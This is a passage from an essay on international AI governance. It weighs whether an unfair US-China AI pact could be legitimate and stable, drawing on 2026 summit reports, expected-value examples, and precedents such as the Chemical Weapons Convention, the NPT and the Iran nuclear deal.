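The United States and China have started talks that could lead to a similar bargain over AI. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides also wanted a human involved before any major military operation, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military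 AI* (2026) pointed out.

So far this looks like a thin modus vivendi. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. At the talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions a planned joint action plan for "strategic stability". Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip limits and an unfinished tariff deal to test the two countries' goodwill.

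Two days after the meeting, the computer scientist Aditya Vashistha complained that everyone else has little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern AI. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, cites estimates of where the world's new AI computing capacity went between 2022 and June 2026. According to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), the United States received about 72%, China 10%, and all other countries, which have about 79% of the world's people, 18%. China has 17% of the world's people, so it also received less than its share by population, and the widest gap is between the United States and everyone else.

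UN Secretary-General Guterres made a similar complaint in Shanghai in July, saying that every nation needs "a seat at the table". The UN had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva earlier that month, Global Issues reported. The Dialogue gives every government a chance to speak, but the US, China and a few companies still make the decisions that matter most.

How much this exclusion matters depends on what the two powers agree to. If they promise to keep humans in charge of their own weapons, they are not ruling anyone else, and Malawians become safer without giving anything up, so the two powers don't need Malawi's permission. It would be different if they used their control of chips to decide who else may train a model. MacAskill's plan, with its 52% American stake and worldwide ban on frontier training, would require that kind of authority, so it needs much more justification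 than anything announced in Shenzhen.

### When an unfair deal is worth having

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill argues that most of the gains from such a project would come from its monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He therefore looks for the most politically feasible version with both features, which may not be the fairest.

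The poor could reasonably agree with him. Suppose a Malawian values the world as it is at 100 and thinks an AI race has a 10% chance of destroying it, so a future with a race is worth 90 to her. A fair treaty would prevent the race and bring her gains worth another 10, but the great powers have only a 30% chance of accepting it. An unfair treaty would prevent the race and bring her nothing else, and it has an 80% chance. If negotiators can try only one:

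- Fair treaty: 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × 90 = 96
- Unfair treaty: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98

She should back the unfair treaty unless the fair one has more than a 40% chance. But she should be suspicious of whoever estimates the chances, because governments that would have to pay for a fair treaty have an interest in calling it unrealistic.

Buchanan and Keohane allow for this kind of compromise, accepting that an institution might be legitimate despite failing one or two of their conditions if the alternative is bad enough, nothing better is feasible, and the institution has the resources and political will to correct the fault. An unfair AI pact would fit this exception better if it set a date for renegotiating the shares.

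A truce can also grow into something better. Rawls thought that people who tolerate each other only because they have to may come to trust the arrangement as it works, and eventually value it for its own sake. Chemical weapons control followed roughly this path. Under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, countries promised not to use chemical weapons, but many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all its members from possessing them. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared.

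That took almost a century, even though chemical weapons were easier to give up than most because they are not very useful against a well-prepared army. The five recognised nuclear powers have not given up their privilege after more than fifty years. Powerful AI would be far more useful than either weapon because it could also run factories and discover medicines, so a country with a privileged position in AI would have even less reason to surrender it.

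### Whether lost legitimacy breaks deals

The Malawian's calculation assumed that the unfair treaty would last. If resentment gave it a one-in-four chance of collapsing straight back into a race, it would be worth 0.8 × (0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 90) + 0.2 × 90 = 96 to her, no more than the fair one. This generously assumes that the fair treaty would never collapse. So the argument for an unfair deal depends partly on how often unfairness destroys deals.

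People sometimes give up money to punish unfairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In many experiments, responders reject offers of less than a fifth about half the time. But they can punish a low offer only because they have a veto. In a variant without one, proposers offer considerably less.

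Resentment seems to make states leave international institutions mainly when their governments have another reason to go. Dellmuth and colleagues note that many African governments think the International Criminal Court holds African leaders to a different standard. In 2017 the African Union adopted a strategy for collective withdrawal, but most African members stayed. The first two countries to leave were Burundi in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, and the court's prosecutor was already looking into alleged crimes in both. Their leaders were protecting themselves, and the court's poor reputation gave them a respectable excuse.

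Countries can also resist a treaty without leaving it. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up stricter rules that give inspectors wider access, but each country can choose whether to accept them. Brazil has refused, and its 2008 defence strategy says it will not accept further obligations until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament. Brazil also wants to protect its uranium enrichment technology, which may be another reason it refuses, but the nuclear powers' broken promise makes refusing easier. An AI pact would need wide access to data centres, and a country that felt cheated could deny that access while remaining a member.

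Backlash can also come from the country that pays. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for sanctions relief. That September the Pew Research Center found that 21% of Americans approved of the deal and 49% disapproved. In January 2016 the United States flew $400 million in cash to Iran, money it owed from an old arms sale, as Iran released American prisoners. Critics called the payment ransom. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to it. Iran then broke the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium almost to weapons grade.

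The appearance of paying off an enemy was only one objection to the Iran nuclear deal. Opponents also disliked it because some limits would expire and it did not cover missiles. President Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, where it would almost certainly have failed, and this made it easier for his successor to abandon it. Congress was similarly reluctant to pay for North Korea's oil in the 1990s. An American president who paid China $10 billion to slow its AI development would also have to choose between asking for approval that might not come and making a deal that the next president could cancel.

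In each of these cases, lost legitimacy mattered because the people who objected had leverage. Brazil could refuse inspections, and American voters could elect a president who opposed the Iran deal. Malawians could consider an AI pact just as illegitimate, but that wouldn't make it less stable unless people with more leverage objected on their behalf. A government that wanted legitimacy only for stability would therefore try to satisfy the people with leverage first. It could hold its meetings in public and show that the pact was preventing a race, and both would cost much less than lifting 811 million people out of extreme poverty.
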